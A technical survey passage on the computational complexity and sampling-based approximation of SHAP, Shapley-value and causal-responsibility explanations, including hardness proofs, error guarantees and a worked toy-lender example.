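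The broadest tractable class for 0/1 models is deterministic, decomposable Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit computes its output from the features through AND, OR and NOT gates. It is decomposable if the branches entering an AND gate never share a feature, and deterministic if no input makes two branches of the same OR gate equal 1. When the features are independent, probabilities can be multiplied at AND gates because of decomposability and added at OR gates because of determinism, so one pass through the circuit gives the mean output.

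The toy lender, written as x1 AND (x2 OR x3), is decomposable but not deterministic, because x2 and x3 can both be 1. Adding their probabilities would give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the OR gate, but the correct value is 3/4. Writing the gate as x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3) fixes this, since 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that computes the scores of such circuits without solving any equations. The algorithm works upward from the features and stores at each gate one sum for every coalition size, much like the aₖ above. At an AND gate, it combines the sums like the coefficients of two multiplied polynomials. At an OR gate, it adds them after adjusting for features that appear in only one branch. Arenas and colleagues later extended the algorithm to features with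 any finite number of values.

Determinism and decomposability are both necessary. Any AND gate can be replaced with an OR gate and some negations, because A AND B equals NOT (NOT A OR NOT B). Replacing every AND gate this way produces a slightly larger circuit with the same outputs. The new circuit is decomposable because decomposability restricts only AND gates, and it has none. If SHAP scores were easy to compute for all decomposable circuits, they would therefore be easy to compute for all circuits. Counting the inputs that a circuit accepts would then be easy too, but this is #P-hard for circuits in general. Removing the OR gates in the same way proves the result for circuits that are only deterministic.

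Exact scores are also hard to compute for some ordinary models. Logistic regression passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that its mean output is #P-hard to compute even when every feature is a fair coin flip. They reduce from counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. This works because the curve is nearly a step when the coefficients are large, so the mean output is close to the fraction of feature combinations whose total passes a threshold. Neural networks built from such curves are at least as hard, because a single neuron is a logistic regression.

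### Which variant is hard for which model

When features are dependent, the conditional and interventional scores can differ greatly in how hard they are to compute.

Conditional scores are hard to compute exactly even for simple models and distributions. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns the value of one feature, under a naive Bayes distribution in which the other features depend on that feature but are otherwise independent of each other. Deciding whether a conditional score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard in this case.

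Computing the conditional scores of such one-feature models is #P-hard when a table of past applicants serves as the whole population. Computing any single v(S) takes just one pass through the table, but different coalitions keep different rows, and no general shortcut exists for adding up the results unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. TreeSHAP was described as a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees, but this hardness result means that no repair could make it compute exact conditional scores from a table in polynomial time.

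Interventional scores are easier here. When the population is a table, the interventional value function is the average of the baseline value functions that use each row in turn as the baseline, and the scores average in the same way. So if a model's baseline scores are easy to compute, its interventional scores from a table are too, requiring one baseline computation per row. Marzouk and colleagues extend this to populations that follow a hidden Markov model, for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. In a hidden Markov model, each feature's value depends on a hidden state that changes from one feature to the next. Tables and independent features are both special cases.

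| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up tree outputs | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if features are independent, NP-hard or worse for a table |
| Tree ensembles that decide by vote | NP-hard | #P-hard, even if features are independent | #P-hard, even if features are independent |
| Neural networks with sigmoid (S-curve) units | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP | #P-hard, even if features are independent | #P-hard, even if features are independent |
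| Recurrent ReLU networks, which read their input in sequence | coNP-hard | NP-hard, even if features are independent | NP-hard, even if features are independent |

(coNP is the mirror image of NP. It consists of the yes/no problems where a "no" has a short proof.)

The first column is the most striking because baseline scores are the simplest of the three. For tree ensembles that vote, Marzouk and colleagues prove hardness using satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given formula true. They start with a formula that has m clauses, all of which must hold. For each clause, they build a tree that votes 1 if the clause holds and an extra feature equals 1. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0, which makes 2m − 1 trees in total, so a majority for 1 requires all m clause trees to vote 1.

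Let x be all ones and the baseline all zeros, so that each coalition of the original features assigns truth values to the formula's variables. Adding the extra feature to a coalition changes the output from 0 to 1 if that assignment satisfies the formula, and changes nothing otherwise. The extra feature therefore has a positive score exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The difficulty of computing exact scores therefore depends on how a lender combines the trees. If the lender adds their outputs into a risk total, exact baseline and interventional scores for the total are easy to compute. If the trees vote on whether to refuse a loan, exact scores for the decision can be hard to compute, even though the trees are no more complicated. Converting the risk total into a probability with an S-curve can also make exact scores hard to compute, because logistic regression is a special case of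 such a model.

Baseline scores are hard to compute exactly for neural networks because computing them would also solve a hard problem about weighted voting. Suppose three parties have 26 seats each, a fourth has 22, and a bill needs 51 votes. Any two of the larger parties can pass a bill, but the small party and one larger party have only 48 votes, so the small party's votes never change a result. Deciding whether a party is powerless in this sense is coNP-complete. Marzouk and colleagues turn any such voting system into a neural network with one feature per party, where a feature's baseline score is below a known threshold exactly when its party is powerless. Checking that a feature has a positive weight does not settle the question, because the small party has 22 seats and still has no influence.

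### Searching for contingency sets

Responsibility is hard to compute for a different reason. Finding a smallest contingency set can require checking a huge number of candidates. With 50 features that are each 0 or 1, there are about 1.9 million contingency sets of size 5 and 8.2 billion of size 10. If features can take more than two values, each set also has many possible settings.

The RESP score requires the same kind of search. In experiments on credit data, Bertossi and colleagues stopped at contingency sets of size 1, and 101 of the 1,020 applicants the model had classified as high-risk got no explanation.

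Computing an exact score from queries alone sometimes requires trying every combination of features that could affect it. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant, except possibly those with one particular combination of features, which includes x1 = 0. For a refused applicant with x1 = 1, the responsibility of x1 is positive if that exception exists and zero if it doesn't. With 50 binary features, the exception could be any of 2⁴⁹ combinations, and ruling it out requires querying them all.

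When the model's formula is available, the problem is hard in a more limited way. The question "does feature i have a contingency set of at most k features?" is in NP, because a suitable set and its new values form a short proof that takes two model evaluations to check. Someone with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question at once, could find the smallest k by binary search, which halves the range of possible sizes with each question and needs at most six questions for 50 features.

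The complexity class FP^NP[log n] consists of the functions computable in polynomial time with queries to an NP oracle, where the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the input size. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman proved that computing responsibility is complete for this class when the model is a Boolean circuit, meaning that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

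Suppose a lender refuses an applicant if x1 = 1 or if an arbitrary formula g is false on the other features. One applicant has x1 = 1 and zeros everywhere else. While x1 = 1, changing zeros to ones never undoes the refusal, so any set of them can serve as a contingency. Changing x1 to 0 then gets the applicant the loan only if the ones make g true. The smallest contingency set for x1 is therefore the smallest set of ones that satisfies g, and finding its size is as hard as any problem in FP^NP[log n].

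The exact level of difficulty depends on how a cause is defined. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern needed a stronger oracle, one that can decide whether some choice works against every reply, for causal models whose variables can take more than two values. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) shows that under an updated definition of cause, even models with two-valued variables require this stronger oracle.

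Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) study a variant for images in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. They look for a smallest set of pixels that is sufficient for the classification when a fixed value masks all the others, and they give each pixel in the set a score of 1 divided by the set's size. They state that computing this score is also FP^NP[log n]-complete, again by binary search. The search finds the size of the smallest sufficient set in the image, but it is less clear that it finds the score of a given pixel, which depends on the smallest sufficient set that includes the pixel and has no smaller sufficient set inside it. The paper proves that even checking a given set for that last condition is coNP-complete.

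Computing responsibility means finding out whether any combination of changes works and how small it can be, while computing a SHAP score can mean counting the combinations that work. An algorithm that counts solutions can answer any NP question by checking whether the count is zero. Nobody knows how to count solutions exactly in polynomial time, even with the answers to NP questions available, and most researchers doubt that it is possible.

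Responsibility can be much easier to compute than SHAP scores, as monotone 2CNF formulas show. Such a formula is a list of feature pairs, and it is true when every pair contains at least one 1. Suppose each pair consists of two different features, and the applicant has all ones. Changing one feature to 0 has no effect, because its partner is still 1. If the partner is already 0, the same change flips the outcome. Every feature on the list therefore has responsibility 1/2, with no computation needed, whereas computing the same applicant's SHAP scores is #P-hard.

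### Worst cases and ordinary models

A hardness proof for a class of models shows only that, under the usual complexity assumptions, no fast method works for every model in the class. The voting ensemble in the satisfiability proof was built to encode a difficult formula, and a lender would not get it by training on loan data. The proofs do not show whether trained models ever contain anything as difficult.

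Some problems in the hard classes are manageable in practice. Bertossi and colleagues computed exact conditional SHAP scores from a table with up to 30 features, although the general problem is #P-hard. Their algorithm stops adding features to a coalition once all the remaining rows have the same outcome, because adding more features cannot change the result. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, but on their data it stopped early enough to be practical.

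Logistic regression can be easy too. Splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is hard only if the numbers have many digits. A credit scorecard that gives a whole number of points from 0 to 100 for each of 20 features has at most 2,001 possible totals. If the features are independent, one can compute the probability of each total by adding one feature at a time, then use those probabilities to compute the exact mean output. Because of the equivalence between averages and scores, one can then compute the SHAP scores too.

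Some models can also be converted into deterministic and decomposable circuits. Arenas and colleagues point to conversions of Bayesian classifiers, random forests and neural networks with binary weights. The conversion can be slow, and for some models it must be, because a fast conversion would give a fast way to count the inputs the model accepts. For other neural networks, verification methods can sometimes bound the scores without computing them exactly.

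Exact scores are more precise than anyone needs. For a 0/1 model with 50 features, leaving a single coalition of 25 features out of the calculation changes a score by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The query-counting argument rules out an exact answer with even one query missing, but not a good approximation with far fewer queries. The #P-hardness results also leave that possibility open, although for some simple formulas even an approximation with small relative error is intractable.

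## What an error guarantee promises, and where none can exist

An approximate score needs a stated limit on its error, either a fixed amount or a percentage of the score. Sampling can achieve a fixed-amount limit with a moderate amount of computation for any model with bounded outputs. A percentage limit is much harder to achieve, and for some very simple formulas no fast algorithm can do so unless NP = RP.

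### Additive and relative error

Let φ be the true score of a feature and φ̂ the estimate from a randomized algorithm. An additive guarantee with error ε and failure probability δ means that

P( |φ̂ − φ| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A relative guarantee scales the allowed error to the score:

P( |φ̂ − φ| ≤ ε · |φ| ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the toy lender, applicant (1,1,1) has a score of 0.458 for x1 and 0.083 for x2. An additive error of 0.01 is about 2% of the first score and 12% of the second. A relative error of 0.01 is 1% of each score.

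A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) is an algorithm that accepts any ε, meets the relative guarantee with probability at least 3/4, and runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Arenas and colleagues also define a weaker scheme, in which ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and the running time only has to be polynomial in the input size. Such a scheme might exist for ε = 0.9 but not for any smaller ε. An FPRAS provides a fixed-ε scheme for every ε, so if no fixed-ε scheme exists, neither does an FPRAS.

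When scores are tiny, an estimate can meet one kind of guarantee and fail the other. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of n warning signs, so f is the OR of n features. The applicant has all n, and any feature not fixed to the applicant's value is an independent fair coin flip. Fixing any one feature guarantees refusal, so v(S) = 1 for every non-empty S, while v(∅) = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. A feature therefore contributes only when it comes first, which happens in 1/n of the orderings, and it then contributes 2⁻ⁿ. Each score is 2⁻ⁿ/n, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ for n = 20.

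An estimate of zero is excellent in additive terms, with an error of 0.00000005. In relative terms it is 100% wrong.

Sampling usually gives this estimate. Suppose each draw picks a random ordering of the features and a random applicant, then records the change in output when the feature is added. The change is 1 about once in 21 million draws and 0 otherwise. After a million draws, the average has about a 95% chance of being exactly 0. Otherwise, it is at least 21 times the true value.

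(The OR is not a hard formula, since anyone who can see it can write down the exact scores. It only shows how far apart the two guarantees are.)

For a loan decision, the additive guarantee is usually enough. The OR lender's output for this applicant differs from its average output by less than one in a million, so there is almost nothing to explain. Relative accuracy matters more for a model that predicts rare events. If its outputs are all close to one in a million, an estimate with an additive error of 0.01 is useless.

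Unlike any additive guarantee, a relative guarantee with ε below 1 also requires the estimate to be nonzero and have the right sign whenever the true score is nonzero. If the true score is zero, the allowed error is zero, so the estimate must be exactly zero. The impossibility proof for DNF formulas, below, depends on these requirements.

### Raising the confidence

Running the algorithm an odd number of times k, with fresh randomness each time, and taking the median of the estimates quickly improves a success probability of 3/4. The acceptable estimates form an interval around the true score. If the median is above this interval, so are more than half the estimates, and the same holds below it. The median can therefore fail only if more than half the runs fail.

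Each run fails with probability at most 1/4, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random numbers, gives

P( median fails ) ≤ e^(−k/8).

So 8 · ln(1/δ) runs, rounded up to an odd number, are enough for any failure probability δ. This gives 37 runs for δ = 0.01, although an exact binomial calculation shows that 19 are enough. For a failure probability of one in a million, it gives 111 runs.

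The median of the runs works better than the mean because the guarantee doesn't limit how wrong a failed run can be, and a single huge value can make the mean badly wrong but not the median.

### One feature, all features, or the total

When a bank reports scores for many features, an error guarantee that holds for each score separately may not hold with the same probability for all of them together. The credit data used by Bertossi and colleagues has 23 features. If each estimate has an independent 5% chance of falling outside its error margin, the chance that at least one does is 69%.

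The standard remedy is the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual chances. Giving each feature a failure probability of δ/n therefore makes all n margins hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The failures don't need to be independent, so the bound still works for the many methods that reuse the same queries for every feature. With the median method, going from 95% confidence for one feature to 95% for all 23 raises the number of runs only from 25 to 51.

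Other guarantees limit the total squared error, the sum of (φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)² over all features. If the total is at most ε², no single error exceeds ε. But researchers often state the limit as a fraction of Σφᵢ², which can allow a large relative error in a small score. For the toy lender, the true scores are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. The estimates 1/2, 0 and 1/8 have the same sum, 5/8, and their total squared error is only 4.7% of Σφᵢ². Yet the estimate for x2 is zero, which would mean it had no influence, and the estimate for x3 is one and a half times its true score.

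Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, prove a guarantee of this type. With a number of queries that grows nearly in proportion to n, their method achieves, with probability 1 − δ,

Σ (φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)² ≤ ε · γ · Σ φᵢ².

The factor γ depends on how well each v(S) can be predicted by adding the scores of the features in S to v(∅). It is a weighted sum of the squared errors of these predictions, divided by the variance of the scores across features. It is zero if each feature contributes the same amount to every coalition it joins and the scores are not all equal. For the toy lender, γ is 5/36, or about 0.14, so the guarantee is strong. For other games, γ can be extremely large.

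Part of the query count in this guarantee grows like 1/δ, so going from 90% to 99.9% confidence multiplies that part by 100. Repeating the estimate and combining the runs takes fewer queries, but a median combines single numbers, and each run returns a list of scores. One can instead keep a run whose list is within distance 2r of more than half of the lists, where r is the error limit for a single run. If more than half the runs succeed, such a run exists, and its list is within 2r of at least one successful list, so it is within 3r of the true scores.

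All these bounds are finite-sample bounds, which hold for the number of queries actually made, whereas an asymptotic result holds only in the limit as that number grows. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, is asymptotic because it relies on the average being close to normally distributed. In the OR example, a million draws usually contain only zeros. The average and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. As a result, this method misses the true score about 95% of the time. For the same draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.003, which is valid but far larger than the score.

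This distinction affects KernelSHAP, a popular software tool. Covert and Lee had derived the asymptotic variance of a modified version, but Musco and Witter report that KernelSHAP itself had no finite-sample guarantee when they first submitted their paper. Later work has provided one.

### No relative guarantee for DNF formulas

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of features or negated features. A lender's list of refusal rules has this form if matching any one rule means refusal. The toy lender's formula in DNF is (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3).

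Arenas and colleagues prove that no fixed-ε scheme exists for the SHAP scores of DNF formulas, for any ε below 1, unless NP = RP. This holds even when every feature is a fair coin flip. The proof uses a relative estimate to test whether a formula is valid, meaning true for every input.

Let g be any DNF formula over n features, and let y be a new feature. The model is g OR y, which is still in DNF. The input being explained has y = 1 and any values for the other features.

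- If a coalition S contains y, the model outputs 1 whatever the missing features are, so v(S ∪ {y}) = 1 for every S. The marginal contribution of y is therefore 1 − v(S), which is never negative.
- If g is valid, v(S) = 1 for every S, so every marginal contribution of y is zero and so is its score.
- If g is not valid, some input makes it false. Together with y = 0, that input makes the whole model output 0, and it has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. So v(∅) is less than 1, and the empty coalition makes a positive contribution to the score. No other coalition can cancel it, so the score is positive.

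The score of y is therefore zero exactly when g is valid. We can test validity by running the supposed scheme and answering "valid" only if the estimate is exactly zero. With probability at least 3/4, the scheme must return zero if g is valid, and at least (1 − ε) times a positive score if it isn't. The answer is therefore right with probability at least 3/4 in both cases.

This would be a BPP algorithm for validity. A DNF formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, and deciding validity is coNP-complete. Swapping the answers "yes" and "no" gives a BPP algorithm for satisfiability, and therefore for every problem in NP.

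The last step, from BPP to RP, has to eliminate false "yes" answers. With a reliable satisfiability test, an algorithm can build a satisfying assignment one variable at a time, keeping a value only if the remaining formula is still satisfiable. It then answers "yes" only if the finished assignment satisfies the original formula, so a false "yes" is impossible.

For example, the formula (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1) OR (NOT x2) is valid, so y scores 0. Without the last term, the formula is false for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the score of y for the applicant with all ones rises to 1/12. With 50 features and a single input that makes g false, the score can be as small as 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. An additive estimate cannot distinguish a score that small from zero, so the proof does not rule out additive guarantees.

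### Why counting is easier

The result is surprising because the number of inputs that satisfy a DNF formula is easy to approximate. Computing this number exactly is #P-hard, but Karp, Luby and Madras published an FPRAS for it in 1989.

The algorithm picks a term with probability proportional to the number of inputs that satisfy it, then picks one of those inputs at random. It keeps the draw only if no earlier term is also true for that input. The number of satisfying inputs equals the fraction of draws kept times the sum of the terms' counts. In the toy lender, each term has two satisfying inputs, and (1,1,1) satisfies both terms. The algorithm therefore keeps 3/4 of its draws on average, which gives 3/4 · 4 = 3, the number of applicants the lender refuses. With m terms, the fraction kept is at least 1/m, so estimating it to a given relative error takes few draws.

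This does not automatically carry over to SHAP scores, because the previous hardness results show that scores and averages are equally difficult only for exact values. The score of y depends on how often g is false, so a method that works from averages has to subtract a number close to 1 from 1. Knowing that g is true for 99% to 100% of inputs gives its mean to within about 1%, but does not establish whether g is ever false.

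### Monotone formulas with two features per term

The validity proof does not work for monotone formulas, which contain no negations, because such a formula is false when every feature is 0 and so is never valid. Arenas and colleagues nevertheless prove the same impossibility for monotone DNF formulas with at most two features per term, a class that includes the toy lender.

The proof uses cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. It turns each node of a graph into a feature and builds a formula with one term "a AND b" for every pair of nodes a and b that are not connected. Each input corresponds to the set of nodes whose features equal 1, and the formula is false exactly when that set is a clique. For the toy lender, the graph has three nodes and a single connection, between x2 and x3. Its five cliques are the empty set, the three single nodes and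 {x2, x3}, and they correspond to the five applicants the lender accepts.

We now add a feature y with OR, as before, and explain the all-ones input. The score of y is a weighted count of the graph's cliques, so approximating it should reveal something about how large they are. But it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph with a clique of m nodes from one whose cliques all have at most m/3 nodes, even when the graph is guaranteed to be one of the two.

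A graph with only small cliques can still have many of them, so the two cases might produce similar scores. To separate them, the proof replaces each node with r copies. Copies of the same node are all connected, and copies of different nodes are connected if the originals were. A clique with ℓ nodes then produces (2ʳ − 1)^ℓ cliques, since any non-empty set of copies can stand in for each node, and this number grows much faster with r for large cliques than for small ones.

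For a graph with n nodes, the proof obtains these bounds on the score of y:

- with a clique of m nodes, at least 2^(mr) / ((nr + 1) · 2^(nr+1));
- with no clique above m/3 nodes, at most 2^(2mr/3 + n) / 2^(nr+1).

Choosing r = n² makes the first bound far larger than the second once n is big enough, and the new graph is only polynomially larger than the old one. For n = 10, m = 6 and r = 100, the score is either at least 2⁻⁴¹¹ or at most 2⁻⁵⁹¹. An estimate with a relative error of 99% would be enough to distinguish the two cases, so a fixed-ε scheme would solve an NP-hard problem with high probability.

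The result extends to monotone 2CNF formulas if we swap 0 and 1 and reverse the output. Arenas and colleagues build on it to show that it is hard to decide which of two features has the higher score.

### The same limit for a black box

These proofs assume that the algorithm can read the formula. An algorithm that can only make queries cannot guarantee a relative error, and this holds without any assumptions about NP. Musco and Witter compare a game in which v is zero for every coalition with one in which v is nonzero for a single coalition. In the first game, every score is zero. In the second, the members of that coalition have nonzero scores, and all other players have nonzero scores of the opposite sign, so an algorithm that guarantees a relative error has to distinguish the two games.

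This takes at least 2ⁿ/2 queries. Suppose the special coalition is chosen at random. Until an algorithm finds it, every query returns zero, so the algorithm behaves as it would in the all-zero game, where it must return zero with probability at least 3/4. After q queries in the game with the special coalition, its chance of returning anything else is therefore at most 1/4 + q/2ⁿ. That chance must be at least 3/4, so q must be at least 2ⁿ/2. For 50 features, this is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ queries.

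An additive guarantee for the same games needs very few queries if v is 1 for the special coalition. With 50 features, only 102 coalitions have 0, 1, 49 or 50 members. An algorithm can query all of them and, if every answer is zero, report zero for every feature. The special coalition then has between 2 and 48 members, so it changes any score by at most 1/2450, about 0.0004.

The factor γ in Musco and Witter's bound reflects the same limit. If the special coalition has t members, γ is one less than the number of coalitions with t members. For t = 25 and n = 50, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, so the bound guarantees nothing useful until the number of queries is also extremely large.

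### When an additive guarantee becomes a relative one

Tiny nonzero scores cause all of these problems. If every nonzero score in a class of games is at least 1/p in absolute value, where p is a polynomial in the input size, then an additive method can achieve any relative error ε below 1. The method runs with additive error ε/(2p), and any estimate smaller than 1/(2p) in absolute value is replaced with zero. A true zero then becomes exactly zero, and a nonzero score keeps its estimate, whose error is at most ε/2 times the score's absolute value. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so the extra precision requires on the order of p² times as many draws, which is still a polynomial factor.

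Databases provide a natural class of this kind. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) scores each fact in a database by its contribution to a query's answer. The players are the facts, and v(S) is 1 if the query is true when only the facts in S are present (along with any that the user takes for granted). A conjunctive query is true if some facts fit a pattern, such as an author, a paper by that author and a citation count for the paper. Computing the scores exactly is as hard as counting for many such queries, but the paper shows that sampling gives an FPRAS for all conjunctive queries and unions of them.

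Nonzero scores cannot be too small because a fixed query needs only a fixed number of facts to be true. Suppose a fact has a nonzero score and the query's pattern has three parts. Then some set of at most two other facts leaves the query false on its own but makes it true once this fact is added. With N facts, the Shapley weight of a coalition of two is 2/(N(N − 1)(N − 2)), and smaller coalitions have larger weights. Adding a fact never makes a true query false, so nothing cancels this contribution. The score is therefore at least about 2/N³.

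A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use, however. For 1,000 facts, this lower bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a fact with that score changes the answer in one random ordering out of 500 million. Estimating the score to within about 10% requires seeing roughly a hundred such changes, which takes about 50 billion orderings. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) confirm that the FPRAS exists but note that practical implementations appear challenging.

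The argument also depends on Shapley's weights. Under the Banzhaf value, a coalition of two has a weight of only 1/2^(N−1), so such a coalition no longer guarantees a score of reasonable size. Livshits and colleagues extend their complexity results to the Banzhaf value, except for the result on relative approximation.

The same reasoning applies to monotone formulas with two features per term if the missing features come from a baseline of all zeros instead of coin flips. For the applicant with all ones, each feature that matters changes the output either on its own or when only one particular partner has been added before it. Its score is therefore at least 1/(n(n − 1)), and sampling gives an FPRAS. The toy lender has three features, so the bound is 1/(3 · 2) = 1/6, and two of its baseline scores (2/3, 1/6 and 1/6) equal it.

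The same holds for interventional scores computed from a table, because they are averages of baseline scores. None of this applicant's baseline scores is negative, so averaging shrinks the minimum only by a factor equal to the number of rows. Fair coin flips correspond to a table with 2ⁿ rows, one for every possible applicant, and the minimum then becomes exponentially small.

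## Estimating Shapley values by sampling feature orderings

A Shapley value is an average over all orderings of the features, so one can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of them. This works for any black-box model, and if the model's outputs are bounded, the estimate has an additive error guarantee.

### The algorithm

For a model f and an explained input x with n features, the steps are as follows.

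1. Draw an ordering of the features uniformly at random and, independently, a background input z from the population.
2. Start from z and query f.
3. Switch the first feature in the ordering to its value in x, query f again, and credit the change in output to that feature.
4. Do the same for the second feature, the third and so on, leaving the earlier ones switched, until the input equals x.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 m times and average each feature's credits.

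One pass takes n + 1 queries and computes one credit for each feature. Suppose the first ordering for the toy lender is 2, 1, 3 and the first background applicant is (0,1,0), whom the lender accepts. Switching x2 to 1 changes nothing because x2 is already 1. Switching x1 gives (1,1,0), which the lender refuses, so x1 gets a credit of 1, and switching x3 then changes nothing. In a second pass, with ordering 3, 1, 2 and background applicant (1,0,0), x3 gets a credit of 1 and the other features get 0. After two passes, the estimates for x1, x2 and x3 are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, while the true scores are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12.

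The estimates keep some of the Shapley value's properties for any number of passes, and others only on average. A feature the model ignores always gets exactly zero. Features x2 and x3 play identical roles, but their estimates can differ, as they do here. In each pass the credits add up to f(x) − f(z), so the estimates add up to f(x) minus the mean output over the backgrounds drawn, which is close but not equal to the population mean. If every coalition has a single fixed value, as with a fixed baseline, the total is exact. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves this for climate models, where the players are the factors behind a simulated change.

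### Why one background draw per ordering is enough

The algorithm never computes v(S), which is itself an average over many background inputs. It does not need to. Write f(x_S, z) for the output when the features in S have their values from x and the rest have their values from z. If B is the set of features before i in the ordering, the credit to i is

f(x_{B ∪ {i}}, z) − f(x_B, z).

For a fixed ordering, the first term averages over z to v(B ∪ {i}) and the second to v(B), so the credit averages to the marginal contribution of i to B. Averaging that contribution over all orderings gives φᵢ, by definition. The estimate is therefore unbiased, even with a single pass. Using the same z in both terms does not introduce bias, because the mean of a difference is the difference of the means whether or not the terms are independent.

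The type of score depends on how z is drawn. Drawing whole rows gives interventional scores, drawing each feature from a separate row gives product-distribution scores, and using a fixed x′ gives baseline scores. The proof does not cover the conditional value function, because the distribution of the missing features would have to change with every switch.

One might still want several backgrounds per ordering, to get a better value for each marginal contribution. For a fixed number of queries this makes the estimate worse. Let A be the variance of the marginal contribution across orderings, and let B be the additional variance from the choice of background. With K backgrounds per ordering and C passes in total, there are C/K orderings, and the variance of the estimate is

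(A + B/K) / (C/K) = (AK + B) / C,

which is smallest at K = 1. For x1 in the toy lender, A is 2/576 and B is 141/576, so using ten backgrounds per ordering raises the variance by about 13%. If A were the larger part, the variance would rise almost tenfold.

*Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks* (2026) instead runs a batch of simulations for every coalition value it needs. Its error analysis requires a number of orderings proportional to 1/ε² and, for each value, a number of simulations that grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes at least sixteen times as many simulations. With one simulation per value, it would take four times as many, and the estimates would still be unbiased.

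### From the Electoral College to feature scores

The method began with measuring voting power. The Shapley–Shubik index of 1954 is the Shapley value of a voting game. It equals the fraction of orderings in which a voter casts the pivotal vote, the one that brings the total high enough to pass a proposal. *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2018) gives the example of three voters with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where a proposal needs 51 to pass. The second voter in every ordering is pivotal, so all three have an index of 1/3.

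In a 1960 RAND memorandum, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley estimated the power of each state in the US Electoral College by shuffling the states at random and counting how often each one was pivotal. They sampled because fifty states have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings. Castro, Gómez and Tejada extended ordering sampling to arbitrary games in 2009 and added a confidence interval. In 2010 and 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to the features of a prediction and added the random background input. They drew a new ordering and background input for each feature, so sampling one contribution for each of n features takes 2n queries, compared with n + 1 when sharing one ordering and background input across all features.

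### How many orderings

The credits to feature i from different passes are independent, and their mean is φᵢ. If they always lie in an interval of length r, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of their average φ̂ᵢ:

P( |φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²/r²).

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derive this and a second bound for the case where one knows the variance σ² of the credits, or an upper limit on it. The average of m credits has variance σ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that it misses its mean by ε or more is at most σ²/(mε²), so it is enough to have

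m ≥ σ² / (δε²).

If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, switching a feature can raise or lower the output by up to 1, so the credits have range r = 2. For ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 4 · ln(40)/0.005, which rounds up to 2,952 orderings. Credits with this range have a variance of at most 1, and at that maximum Chebyshev's inequality requires 8,000 orderings.

Replacing δ with δ/n makes the error limit hold for all n features at once, by the union bound, even if their estimates use the same orderings.

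| Features scored together | Orderings | Model queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,952 | 5,904 |
| 20 | 5,348 | 112,308 |
| 50 | 6,081 | 310,131 |
| 1,000 | 8,478 | 8,486,478 |

The number of orderings grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 20 features to 50 adds 733 orderings, or 14%, while the number of queries nearly triples because each pass is longer. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applies the same argument to scores for every channel at every position of its input. With 20 channels and 1,000 positions, there are 20,000 scores to control together, and each position needs 10,874 orderings, about twice as many as it would need alone.

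Chebyshev's inequality lacks this advantage because its sample size is proportional to 1/δ. For 50 features, it requires 400,000 orderings. It is the better choice only when δ is moderate and the variance is small. With r = 2 and δ = 0.05, the variance must be below about 0.37.

The choice of r matters because m depends on its square. Every credit for applicant (1,1,1) of the toy lender is 0 or 1, because switching a feature to 1 never turns an acceptance into a refusal. Someone who knows this can use r = 1 and needs only 738 orderings per feature. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, use r = 1 without such a reason. Their players are training examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S. An extra example can lower the accuracy as well as raise it, so credits can range from −1 to 1. The correct r is therefore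 2, and their formula gives only a quarter of the orderings that the guarantee requires.

### The central-limit objection

Castro and colleagues gave their estimates an asymptotic confidence interval based on the central limit theorem, with a standard error computed from s, the standard deviation of the observed credits. Maleki and colleagues object that for any finite m, the distribution of the average differs from a normal distribution by an amount that depends on the distribution of the credits, which is unknown for a black box. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds this difference, but computing the bound requires information about the credits that only the exact calculation would reveal.

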